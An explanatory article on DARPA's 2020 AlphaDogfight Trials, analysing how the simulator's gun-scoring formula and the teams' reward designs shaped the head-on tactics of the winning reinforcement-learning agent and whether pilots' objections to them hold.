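# The AlphaDogfight Trials: telling tactical insight from simulator exploitation

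## What were the AlphaDogfight Trials, and what happened in the five fights against the pilot?

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a competition in which eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated fighter aircraft against each other at close range. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the competition from September 2019 to August 2020. On the last day, the winning program, written by a small company called Heron Systems, beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated gunfights. It won largely by flying straight at him and scoring hits nose to nose. American pilots are not allowed to attack this way in training, and some of them thought it unrealistic.

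### Why DARPA chose a dogfight

The trials were a preliminary to a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which is mainly about pilots' trust in combat software. DARPA's web page *ACE* describes a cockpit in which the pilot chooses the strategy, targets and weapons while software handles the manoeuvring, so that one person can direct several uncrewed aircraft at once. Pilots will accept this only if they believe the software can fight. ACE therefore planned to move from simulation to small drones and then to full-size jets. By 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), it had flown a software-controlled F-16 against one flown by a human.

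DARPA chose dogfights, meaning fights between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other, even though it expected them to be rare in future wars. According to its announcement of the programme, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), a dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. New pilots also learn close combat as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and DARPA described that training as a "crucible" for both skill and trust. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, gave a more technical reason in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the result. He called dogfighting "a closed-world problem that an AI algorithm can learn really well", whereas he thought machines were a long way from managing a whole battle.

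New pilots at this stage learn basic fighter maneuvers, the standard moves and habits for a close-range fight between two aircraft. Much of this depends on the merge, the moment when the two opponents meet and pass each other. Both then turn hard to come back round and merge again. Colin Price, the squadron commander in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, compares this to chess, because the best pilots think two or three merges ahead. A pilot who gains a few degrees of turn at each pass ends up behind the other aircraft, in what pilots call the control zone, where he can counter any escape and take a comfortable shot.

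A head-on gunshot, which pilots call a forward-quarter shot, is a gun attack on an aircraft flying towards the shooter. If it works at the first merge, the fight ends without a second one.

The trials allowed only guns, not missiles. Price regards the guns-only fight as the true sport of fighter pilots because it tests who can use and regain speed and altitude most efficiently over a series of merges. For DARPA's purposes, the restriction also reduced the contest to flying and aiming, about as simple as air combat gets.

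### The arena and the agents

DARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build the simulated arena. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the laboratory's own account of the work. APL built the simulation around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. It also created practice opponents, evaluated the entries and hosted the events, so the teams had to supply only the agents.

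In this field, an agent is a computer program that observes a situation and chooses actions. In the trials, each agent received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft and controlled its own aircraft's stick, rudder and throttle up to 50 times per simulated second. The entries ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built the entry of the defence company Lockheed Martin.

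Lockheed and Heron, the two finalists, both used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent tries something and receives a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the agent to collect more reward in future. The agent doesn't need to be shown good manoeuvres, although Lockheed's engineers did work pilots' advice into the reward. For instance, they rewarded one component of their agent for getting into the control zone behind an opponent, and other components just for pointing the nose at the target. These other components learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

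An agent learning to fight by trial and error needs an opponent, preferably one that keeps improving. In self-play, the agent trains against current and earlier copies of itself. APL's software kept a stock of old copies for its own agents to fight, and whenever the newest agent beat them often enough, the software added a frozen copy of it to the stock. Heron used a more varied league of 102 agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. The company told Aviation Week that its final agent, Falco, had trained for about five weeks in total, on at least four billion examples.

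All of that experience came from a simulator. Training strengthened any habit that earned reward there, whether or not it would have helped a real F-16, and the method provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

### From eight teams to one

The teams were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team had four people. Heron had 30, according to Trevithick (2020) in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*.

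They first competed at APL on 19–21 November 2019 and again on 28–30 January 2020, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). A later DARPA release, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), puts the first event in October, but APL and DARPA's other releases agree on November. APL supplied the opponents both times. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A scripted one chose stock responses according to the state of the fight, and the most advanced had trained by self-play.

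In November the teams flew simulated F-15s badly. Benjamin Bell, who led the work on Falco, admitted that a week before the event Heron's agents were "not very good at flying". The Daily Beast's *Inside the Wild Finale of DARPA’s Simulated Drone Dogfights* quotes Justin Mock, an F-16 pilot who watched the early events and later commentated on the final, as saying that the better agents did well against opponents that behaved as they had in training but struggled against any that did "something even just a little different". By January the teams were flying simulated F-16s, and flying much better. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE and had flown F-16s himself, said that to pilots it looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers.

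The pandemic then delayed the final from April to August and moved it online from Las Vegas. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) records that the teams used the delay for virtual practice rounds in May and July. APL broadcast the final on 18–20 August, with a commentary desk like a sports channel's. On the first day, each team faced five of APL's agents. On the second, the teams played each other. The best four went into a knockout on the third day. Each knockout match had 20 rounds, all from a neutral start, in which neither aircraft has an advantage in position.

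Each aircraft had a weapons engagement zone, a narrow cone in front of its nose. An opponent inside that cone automatically lost "health", without the simulated guns firing any bullets. The first aircraft to reach zero health lost, and a round with no loser after 300 simulated seconds was a draw.

Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 kills to 2 in one semi-final, and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2 in the other. Heron then beat Lockheed 16 to 4 in the final.

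The final was closer than that last score suggests, because Heron's win depended heavily on the first nose-to-nose exchange. Pope and colleagues, who were on the losing Lockheed team, write that their agent usually died in that exchange, and that Heron's usually survived it with only a little health left. When Lockheed's agent survived it, it generally went on to gain the advantage. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from further away, where each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to break off and look for a better position for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

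Its agent fought other opponents in much the same way. Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) describes it turning towards the enemy at once, flying directly at it and veering off at the last possible moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other agents it made 213 kills and died 16 times. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Bell explained that the agent was aggressive because it gave equal weight to doing damage and avoiding it, so it would accept a neutral merge at a 51% chance of a kill. A human pilot might want better odds because losing could mean death.

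### Five fights with Banger

DARPA gave only the pilot's call sign, Banger, for security reasons. He flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The Air Force Weapons School, roughly the Air Force's counterpart to the Navy's Top Gun, runs the course.

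Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset, which let him turn his head to follow the other aircraft. The display gave him some help that a real cockpit lacks: it showed both aircraft's health and an enlarged outline of the enemy, pointed an icon towards the opponent whenever it left his view, and flashed red when he was taking hits. APL designed these aids with current and former pilots, intending them to match the information that the agent received. The agent still got exact numbers on everything, while Banger had to read a display, and Bell conceded that the headset put Banger at a disadvantage. The chair did spare him the physical strain of hard turns, though.

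The five fights started from neutral positions at varying altitudes. Although Banger had watched the earlier matches, he began by flying more or less as the Air Force had taught him. The first four fights went badly for him and ended quickly, and DeMay and colleagues describe "quick kills at the merge". Pressman (2020) reported in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won* that when the agent flew straight at Banger, he tried to dodge, and it twisted round behind him more easily than a human pilot could. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said in an interview between rounds.

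Accounts differ on how long the five fights took. Pressman says the agent won all five rounds "in under two minutes", while Aviation Week says the match was over in ten. Perhaps Pressman counted only flying time and Aviation Week counted the whole session.

Banger learned as he went, which the rules did not allow the agent to do, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine he survived longer in each round. In the fifth, he stopped meeting the agent at close quarters. He turned away from it at high G and manoeuvred aggressively out of the plane in which it was turning, which let him survive the early merges. He also took the fight down towards the hard deck, the simulator's minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, below which an aircraft counted as destroyed.

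This was a shrewd idea because, according to Bell, Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had since made it a priority to reduce that number to zero, and Falco stayed above the hard deck. The two aircraft ended up circling at low altitude at 9 G, nine times the force of gravity, in what pilots call a rate fight, where the aircraft that turns faster wins. Price, who once held 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, points out that a real pilot would have found this exhausting and that software does not tire. Banger lost even though he was sitting in a chair and felt none of that force.

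Price counted 15 valid gun employments for the agent over the five fights and none for the pilot. The simulation had no bullets, so an "employment" presumably means that one aircraft caught the other in its weapons engagement zone. The agent averaged three per fight, so the typical win took more than one hit. Price attributed the result only partly to head-on shooting. He was equally struck by how efficiently the agent managed its speed and altitude and by how well it sustained hard turns. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course, winning 5–0.

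DARPA officials were pleased but careful in their claims. Mock credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability", but Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reported that in the same broadcast he limited the success to "this specific scenario". Javorsek especially welcomed the forbidden shots, in which the agents exploited safety limits that human pilots obey. FlightGlobal quotes him as saying this was "exactly what we want", because it let the Air Force explore tactics that it will not risk trying with people. But he also told reporters that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone".

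Those two remarks suggest different explanations for the result. Pilots who may never practise a head-on gunshot could easily have overlooked a good tactic, and a program with nothing to lose would be well suited to finding it. But a program that exploited a flaw in the simulated gun, or in the perfect information the simulator gave it, would also have beaten Banger 5–0 and looked just as daring on the broadcast. The score therefore doesn't show whether the winning tactic was a discovery about air combat or about the simulator.

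## How did the simulator score a gunshot, and why did that favour flying head-on?

The AlphaDogfight simulator modelled the F-16's flight in detail but used a one-line formula for its gun. An aircraft lost health while it was in front of its opponent's nose, and lost it faster at shorter range, whatever the direction of the attack. Two aircraft flying straight at each other could therefore do lethal damage in about two seconds, before either had gained a better position.

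### The simulated aircraft

The flight model, JSBSim, calculated motion in six degrees of freedom, so each aircraft could move along three axes and rotate about all three. In much earlier research on air combat, agents chose from a menu of ready-made manoeuvres such as "climb" or "turn". In the trials they worked the aircraft's controls directly, up to 15,000 times in a full 300-second fight. Pope and colleagues, the Lockheed Martin team, report that the JSBSim software is generally considered very accurate on aerodynamics. But the F-16 model that the teams flew in it was unclassified and open-source, according to Aviation Week, and may not have matched the real aircraft's performance exactly.

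Lockheed's engineers found that the same agent, starting from the same position, could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose it on another. The outputs differed by only about a millionth, perhaps because the processors rounded numbers differently, but at 50 commands a second the differences compounded until the aircraft had drifted well off its original path. The engineers dealt with this by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its commands to two.

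The agents received exact information, without the errors that a radar or camera would introduce. It included the health of both aircraft and was as complete for an opponent behind the agent as for one in front. DeMay and colleagues count this "perfect state information" among the unrealistic features of the contest. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, agreed that the agent had a great advantage over the human, and said the trials were meant to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously.

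Pope and colleagues list two ways for an aircraft to lose its health: the opponent's gun, and flying below the hard deck at 1,000 feet. They don't list collisions, and the simulator left out the safety "bubble" that training rules put around each aircraft. So an agent could apparently fly within a few feet of its opponent without being penalised for the risk, although the software may have accounted for collisions in a way the paper doesn't mention.

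### The simulated gun

Pope and colleagues describe the weapons engagement zone as a cone 2 degrees wide that begins 500 feet ahead of the aircraft and ends at 3,000 feet. Heron's Benjamin Bell mentioned a 1-degree cone in interviews, but he was probably measuring from the centre line, since Lockheed's agent earned its reward for a hit when its nose was within 1 degree of the target. The cone is about 17 feet across at 500 feet and 105 feet across at 3,000 feet.

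While an opponent was inside the cone, it lost health at this rate:

damage per second = (3,000 − r) / 2,500

Here r is the range in feet, and an undamaged aircraft has a health of 1. The rate was zero at 3,000 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 and 0.8 at 1,000. It reached 1 at 500 feet, and the gun had no effect at closer range.

Agents had no trigger to pull and only had to point the automatic cone at the opponent. Bell told Aviation Week that this spared the teams from teaching an agent when to fire, a decision for which training data are "really sparse". An agent trying actions at random would rarely fire at the right moment, so it would rarely learn anything from firing.

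Range is the only variable in the formula. A hit from 1,000 feet in front did as much damage per second as a hit from 1,000 feet behind, no matter how fast the target was crossing the shooter's path or closing. Unlike real gunnery, the simulator did not penalise head-on shots.

The simulator also returned its own reward, which favoured early damage. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), a first account of the Lockheed agent, defines this reward as the area under the curve of the opponent's damage over the 300 seconds, or zero if the agent itself died. If the curve stays at its final level after a kill, a kill at 10 seconds gives a reward of 0.97 and a kill at 200 seconds gives 0.33. The teams could train on other rewards, and Lockheed did, but an agent that maximised this one would have had good reason to attack at the first merge.

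### The arithmetic of a head-on pass

Suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other, each with its nose exactly on the other, and that the distance between them shrinks at a constant v feet per second. They cross the 2,500-foot depth of the zone in 2,500/v seconds. During that time the damage rate climbs steadily from 0 to 1, so its average is one half. The total damage to each aircraft is therefore

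½ × 2,500/v = 1,250/v

A single pass can destroy the target if it does at least 1 unit of damage, the whole of the target's health. This requires a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second or less, or about 370 knots for each aircraft. At 350 knots each, the closing speed is about 1,181 feet per second, the pass through the zone lasts 2.1 seconds and the damage is 1.06. The target is destroyed at a range of about 570 feet, when the aircraft are less than half a second from colliding.

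If one aircraft stops shooting at 800 feet, the damage rate climbs only to 0.88, averaging 0.44 over 2,200/v seconds. The total damage is 968/v, or 0.82 at 350 knots each, so the target survives. Giving up the last 300 feet of the 2,500-foot zone loses the shooter more than a fifth of the damage.

| Speed of each aircraft | Closing speed | Damage in a full pass | Damage if the shooter stops at 800 ft |
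|---|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 1,013 ft/s | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 350 knots | 1,181 ft/s | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 400 knots | 1,350 ft/s | 0.93 | 0.72 |

An agent that always stopped at 800 feet could have got a kill in one pass only if both aircraft were flying at about 287 knots or less. Timing mattered at least as much as speed. At 350 knots each, the first fifth of a second inside the zone does about 0.01 of damage and the last fifth does 0.19, so the same lapse in aim loses roughly 20 times as much damage at the end of the pass as at the beginning.

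These figures are upper limits for one pass at an assumed speed. Aircraft in the trials turned, climbed and changed speed as they closed, and no agent aimed perfectly. At 350 knots each, a shooter that falls 6% short of the maximum damage does not destroy its target. That fits Colin Price's count of three gun employments per fight against Banger, even though one good pass could in principle have been enough.

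The traditional attack from behind was still effective under this formula. An aircraft that follows its opponent at the same speed, 1,500 feet back, does 0.6 damage per second and kills in about 1.7 seconds. This is slightly quicker than the head-on kill, and much safer because the target can't shoot back. A pursuer whose aim slips can also correct it and keep firing, whereas a head-on shooter has only those two seconds.

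But the pursuer first has to get behind the opponent, and a competent opponent will spend the whole fight preventing that. In a fight from a neutral start, both sides could take the head-on shot at the first merge. An agent only had to keep its nose on the target.

But a head-on pass gives the opponent the same shot. If both aircraft aim perfectly throughout the approach, both run out of health at the same moment. The pass therefore favours whichever agent aims more steadily or keeps shooting for longer. Heron's agent did both in the final against Lockheed Martin.

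### Why Lockheed Martin's agent broke off

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, scored more shots than Heron's in that final, but it tended to turn away inside about 800 feet. The worked example shows how much this hurt it.

If both aircraft fly at 350 knots with perfect aim, each has 18% of its health left when they are 800 feet apart. If PHANG-MAN then begins a 9 G turn, its nose swings away at about 28 degrees per second, so within 0.04 seconds Heron's agent is outside its cone and PHANG-MAN stops doing damage. Heron's agent needs another fifth of a second to finish the kill, and in that time the turn moves PHANG-MAN only about 6 feet off its old path. Heron's cone still reaches about 10 feet to each side of its centre when the kill comes, so PHANG-MAN is still inside it. Heron's agent survives with about 15% of its health.

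This is close to what happened in most rounds of the final, which Heron's agent won with little health left. The match gives the calculation some support, although a different speed or worse aim would change the numbers.

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, had two levels. The lower level had three policies, each a neural network trained separately to fly the aircraft in its own style. One sought the control zone, and the others were the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter". At the upper level, a selector chose ten times a second which of the three would fly the aircraft.

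The two shooters had rewards of the same form:

reward = pointing penalty + reward for hitting + penalty for being hit + penalty for flying too low

The pointing penalty grew with the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, regardless of which way the opponent was facing. The aggressive shooter got more reward for a hit at about 1,200 feet than at 2,000 feet, as in the simulator's formula. The conservative shooter got the same reward at both ranges, so it learned to hold a scoring position even when the score was low. It also put equal weight on avoiding hits at all ranges, whereas the aggressive shooter put less weight on avoiding distant ones.

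The engineers suspect that two of their training choices caused the early break-off. One was giving both aircraft ten times the normal health while training the shooters, because fights were ending so soon after the first hit that the agents saw too little shooting to learn from. A head-on pass that does 1.06 of damage kills in the contest, but in training it took away only about a tenth of the opponent's health. Both aircraft always survived the merge with most of the fight still to come, so their positions afterwards mattered more than the damage they had done. In the contest, Lockheed's agent prepared for the next pass but was usually killed before it could make one.

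The engineers also suspect that they inadvertently trained PHANG-MAN to give away "near victories". The simulator reported the opponent's health, but they did not pass that number on to PHANG-MAN, so it could not detect when an opponent was one hit from destruction. They also gave it no reward for reducing the opponent's health to zero.

Their published equations suggest a further cause, which they don't mention. In both shooters' rewards, the value of a hit fades below 1,000 feet and is almost gone at 800, while the penalty for being hit doesn't fade until about 400 feet. The table compares the values from the equations with the damage the simulator awarded.

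| Range | Simulator's damage per second | Aggressive shooter's reward for hitting | Conservative shooter's reward for hitting | Aggressive shooter's penalty for being hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 0.40 | 2.95 | 3.00 | −3.14 |
| 1,200 ft | 0.72 | 3.72 | 2.95 | −3.57 |
| 1,000 ft | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.50 | −3.68 |
| 800 ft | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −3.78 |
| 600 ft | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −3.88 |

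At 800 feet, the aggressive shooter could gain 0.04 for hitting its opponent and lose 3.78 for being hit, so turning away was sensible. The selector's reward had the same fade, so nothing at the upper level corrected the habit of turning away. Meanwhile, the simulator awarded its highest damage at the ranges where PHANG-MAN had learned that hits were worth almost nothing.

A misprint is possible, since another equation in the same table contradicts its description. It is described as a penalty for flying too close, but as written it would punish the agent for being too far away. However, the formula for the aggressive shooter's bonus uses the same limit of 1,000 feet, and the agent did break off just inside it. I think the fading reward is at least as good an explanation as the tenfold health. Pope and colleagues don't compare agents trained with and without either feature, so their results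 can't show how much each contributed.

Lockheed's own tests were unlikely to expose the problem. The team tested 13 versions of its agent, each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The version it chose won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57. The opponents resembled earlier versions of rival teams' agents, but Lockheed had built all three, and their rewards for hitting faded below 1,000 feet just as PHANG-MAN's did. Probably none of them would press a head-on attack as far as Heron's agent did.

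Agents rarely succeeded in the simulator early in training, so a team could add extra rewards for behaviour that experts thought useful, a technique called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues at APL warn that reward shaping often encourages behaviour that nobody intended. It can also keep an agent from finding the best strategy, because the designer has already specified part of the solution. The APL engineers preferred to start their own agents on easier versions of the task and make it harder step by step. PHANG-MAN illustrates both problems. Its designers had built in a preference about range that wasn't part of the contest's scoring, and the agent followed that preference.

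### How Heron's agent learned to keep shooting

Heron prescribed less and relied on a long training run to teach the agent the rest. Darcey told Overt Defense that the reward depended basically on the angle and distance to the target, with some other terms built on those. Other teams had combined learning with hand-written expertise or, like Lockheed, with a hierarchy of separate policies. Heron's agent used reinforcement learning to learn everything from handling the aircraft to choosing tactics, and Darcey told Janes that this was why it won.

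Heron first trained its agents with soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm Lockheed used, but they stopped improving. In February or March 2020 the company switched to proximal policy optimization, another standard algorithm, and more or less restarted training. In a question-and-answer session that Tech Monitor reported, Bell credited the company's league of opponents with making the final agent robust enough to beat anyone.

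Reports differ widely on how much Heron's agent trained. *AI Versus Ace*, a short news item, gives four billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of experience. The two numbers can't both be right, because each dogfight would have lasted a tenth of a second. Darcey told Overt Defense that the four billion were steps of simulated time, which he thought were a tenth of a second long. Four billion such steps come to 12.7 years. But he also said that the agent Heron submitted had 31 years of flight time, and Aviation Week gives 30.

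The 12-year figure probably comes from converting four billion steps into time, and the true total was probably higher. Aviation Week reports "at least" four billion steps, and 31 years would take nearly ten billion. I would use the company's figure of 31 years. Even 31 years allows only about 3.3 million full-length fights, so claims of "billions of dogfights" must be mistaken.

A tenth of a second is also about how often Heron's agent changed its commands. The simulator allowed 50 changes a second, and Bell believed that most competitors used all 50. In the example's two-second head-on pass, Heron's agent would issue about 21 commands and Lockheed's about 106. Bell thought the slower rate was an advantage because it made the flying smooth. It forced the agent to anticipate its path about three seconds ahead, longer than the whole pass. When both aircraft were nose-on, he said, Heron won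 by doing damage in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's aim had slipped out of the cone.

Nobody at Heron told the agent to shoot at the merge. Darcey guessed that the agents in the league became so good at conventional manoeuvring that they could rarely get behind one another, and many fights ended in draws. Agents that opened with a head-on shot won more often, and the tactic spread because Heron kept the winners. He added that Heron's agent could still fight conventionally, and was able to get behind Lockheed's agent or Banger and shoot when they declined the head-on merge.

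I find this plausible, but the tactic was less surprising than it may sound. A reward for pointing at the target and being close to it already rewards most of what a head-on attack involves. Lockheed's shooters, trained with a different algorithm, also learned to attack head-on. The two teams shared a simulator in which the direction a shot came from didn't matter and an agent fired just by pointing its nose at the enemy.

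The draws also help to explain Bell's remark to Sandboxx News that the agent would enter a neutral merge for a 51% chance of a kill. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, and every head-on pass ends in a win or a loss, a 51% chance of winning is worth 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 on average. That is slightly better than the 0 from another careful draw, so over thousands of training fights an agent would learn to take the chance. A pilot who thinks being killed is nine times as bad as a kill is good would need a chance above 90% to make the same pass worthwhile. Bell said that Heron could adjust its agent to put more weight on its own safety.

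## Why did pilots call the head-on gunshots unrealistic, and which objections hold?

Pilots called the head-on gunshots unrealistic because their training rules forbid them, a person can rarely make one, and trying risks a collision with the target or its wreckage. They also objected that the agent knew exactly where its target was, which no real pilot does. The training rules are only a custom, which an enemy could ignore. The other objections are based on real differences between the simulator and air combat, although in one respect the simulated gun was weaker than the real one.

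### What the training rules forbid

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) sets the limits for practice fights. Aircraft must normally stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and in some student training. An attacker within 45 degrees of the target's nose must also stop any gun attack once the range is under 9,000 feet. This position corresponds to more than 135 degrees of "aspect", the attacker's angle measured from the target's tail.

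Two fighters flying head-on at 350 knots each close 9,000 feet in about 7.6 seconds. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so a pilot who obeyed the rule would have given up the attack about five seconds before he could score.

Those rules date from November 2022. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), the edition in force during the trials, came out six weeks before the final and may have been worded differently. But Air & Space Forces Magazine described much the same limits after the match: a ban on passing within 500 feet and a restriction on the angle from which pilots may fire the gun.

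Colin Price, the Navy squadron commander who analysed the match for The War Zone, says the ban exists because two aircraft that point at each other to use their guns can easily collide. He adds that because pilots can't practise the shot, most aren't in the habit of taking it as they approach the merge. Presumably they have had little practice defending against it either.

After the match, Banger similarly said that the training and thinking ingrained in an Air Force pilot had not limited the agent. Air & Space Forces Magazine goes further, saying that the agent exploited pilots' habits, but that is the reporter's conclusion, not a quotation from Banger. Before the fifth fight, Banger gave a narrower diagnosis: "That initial turn is where I lose a lot of life," according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

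The training ban on head-on gunshots doesn't show that the tactic is unrealistic. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor and former F-16 pilot, told Sandboxx News that a real engagement "doesn't have those cuffs" and that the enemy can always do something unexpected. Price says that the goal at the merge is to hit the enemy before he can shoot, and that training sometimes obscures this because practice fights continue after the first shots. Pilots arrive at the debriefing proud of their gun footage, then learn that the other aircraft had shot them well before. In a guns-only fight from a neutral start, the head-on shot is usually the earliest one available, so it serves the goal Price describes even though it breaks the training rules.

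Banger's most successful defence, in the fifth fight, would also have broken the training rules. The Air Force manual sets a floor of 5,000 feet above the ground for unlimited manoeuvring, and below that height most defenders may only turn level or climb. The fight ended in a 9 G turn far below that floor, near the simulator's hard deck. If breaking a training rule made a tactic unrealistic, this defence would have been unrealistic as well.

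The training ban on head-on gunshots limits what the 5–0 score can prove. Banger had never been allowed to practise the tactic, so he had to invent a defence during four short fights, and in the fifth he survived the early merges. Some of the agent's margin probably came from surprise, and a squadron that had trained against head-on shots for a month might do much better.

### How the simulated gun compares with the real one

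Price also calls the head-on attack a "low probability shot". To hit a target with a gun, a pilot must continually judge its plane of motion, its range and the lead, which is how far ahead of it to aim. Price says this is hard even from behind, where the two aircraft close slowly. He estimates that a pilot attacking head-on has about three seconds to track the target, judge the shot and fire, while also trying to avoid a collision.

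The simulator did not exaggerate the time available for a head-on shot. Two aircraft flying at 350 knots each would cross its scoring zone in 2.1 seconds, slightly less than Price's window.

Head-on shots also need less lead than most gun attacks. An aircraft flying straight at the shooter hardly moves sideways in his view, so he can aim almost directly at it. If it were crossing his path at right angles at 350 knots, he would have to aim between 8 and 9 degrees ahead of it. The simulated gun needed no lead from any direction, so an agent could score on a crossing target while pointing where a real gun would miss. Pope and colleagues write that Lockheed Martin's agent beat its human opponent with shots from the side as well as head-on. Its side shots were probably less realistic than its head-on shots.

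The real F-16 carries an M61A1 Vulcan, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon. According to commonly published figures, it fires 6,000 rounds a minute at a muzzle velocity of about 3,400 feet per second, with a load of about 510 rounds. Its dispersion, the scatter of its bullets, is about 8 milliradians, so 80% of the rounds pass through a circle 8 feet across at a range of 1,000 feet. The table compares that circle with the simulator's scoring cone. It also gives the bullets' flight time to an approaching target when both aircraft are flying at 350 knots, and how far the target could move sideways in that time with an instant 9 G turn.

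| Range when fired | Width of the scoring cone | Circle containing 80% of real rounds | Flight time to a head-on target | Sideways movement in a 9 G dodge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ft | 105 ft | 24 ft | 0.65 s | 62 ft |
| 2,000 ft | 70 ft | 16 ft | 0.44 s | 28 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 35 ft | 8 ft | 0.22 s | 7 ft |
| 500 ft | 17 ft | 4 ft | 0.11 s | 2 ft |

These flight times ignore air resistance, so the real ones would be slightly longer.

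The simulator's scoring cone was more than four times as wide as the stream of bullets. If the shooter's aim is off by half a degree at 2,000 feet, the centre of the stream passes about 17 feet from the centre of the target. Most of the bullets stay within 8 feet of the stream's centre, so they miss the fuselage, and at best a few might clip a wingtip. The simulator would still award full damage for that range, because its cone extended 1 degree to each side. An attack that scored well in the trials could therefore have missed with a real gun.

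But for a shooter with perfect aim, the simulated gun was much too weak at long range. If we treat the front of an F-16 as a disc 8 feet across and assume that the bullets scatter in a normal distribution, about a third of the rounds would hit at 2,000 feet. At 100 rounds a second, that is more than 30 hits per second, and a handful of explosive 20 mm shells can cripple a fighter. The simulator took away only 0.4 of the target's health in a full second at that range.

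So the chance of a hit depends mostly on how well the shooter aims. Price was describing what a person can do, and he was impressed by how quickly the agent could refine its aim. But the contest only required an agent to point within 1 degree of its target, while a real gun would need closer to a quarter of a degree. We can't tell from the scores whether Heron's agent was usually a tenth of a degree off centre or nine-tenths.

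Pressman described the simulated gun as "essentially a laser beam". Its shots took no time to arrive, which matters most when the target dodges. A real bullet fired from 2,000 feet takes nearly half a second to arrive, by which time a hard-turning target could be 28 feet from where the shooter expected it. In the simulation, damage was instantaneous, so an agent only had to keep its nose on the target. A real gun would have given Banger's dodges a better chance. The delay matters less against an opponent that is trying to shoot back, because that opponent must also keep its nose on the shooter, which makes it easy to predict.

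Ammunition is a smaller problem. At full rate the gun empties in about five seconds, while the simulator set no limit on ammunition. An agent that fired through the whole scoring zone would use about 210 rounds in each pass and run out during its third. If it held its fire until 2,000 feet, it would use about 130 rounds per pass and could make nearly four passes. But it would need to learn when to fire, which the simulator never required, and to allow for the fraction of a second that the barrels take to spin up.

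Head-on gun attacks have worked in war, though the best-known successes involved propeller aircraft. From late 1942, German fighters attacked American B-17 bombers from the front, where the bombers' defensive guns were weakest. The B-17s were large targets that held their course in formation. American naval pilots in the Pacific also used head-on shots against the more agile Japanese Zero. These successes don't show that the attack works for jets, which have less time to aim and fire. There is also weak evidence against it from a single miss on 10 May 1972, when a North Vietnamese MiG-17 fired its guns head-on at an F-4 Phantom flown by the American ace Randy Cunningham.

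### Would the shooter survive?

The ban on close passes exists mainly to prevent training accidents, but keeping 500 feet away also helps protect a single-engine fighter like the F-16 in combat. The Center for Public Integrity explains that a pilot who blows up an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris, suck metal into his engine and lose his own aircraft.

A collision would also be hard to avoid at the end of a full simulated attack. If both aircraft are flying at 350 knots, a shooter that holds its aim until the range is 500 feet has 0.42 seconds before they meet. An instant 9 G turn would move it about 26 feet off its path in that time, which is less than the F-16's wingspan. A real F-16 would move less because it takes time to build up to 9 G.

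The opponent could help by turning away as well, but only if it turned in a different direction. In practice fights, the U.S. Air Force requires two aircraft that meet head-on to move to the right, unless that would make their paths cross. The one with its nose higher must try to pass above the other. Enemies have no such agreement, so both could pull up at the last moment and still collide.

Heron's agent sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponents. An aircraft would have to begin the idealised turn about 1,000 feet away to miss by 100 feet without the opponent's help. It would have to begin about 2,200 feet away to keep the 500-foot separation that the training rules require, and by then a perfectly aimed attack would have taken only about a tenth of the target's health. The same attack kills if it continues until the aircraft are 500 feet apart. A simulator that enforced the minimum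 separation would therefore have made a head-on kill in one pass almost impossible, even without the ban on firing.

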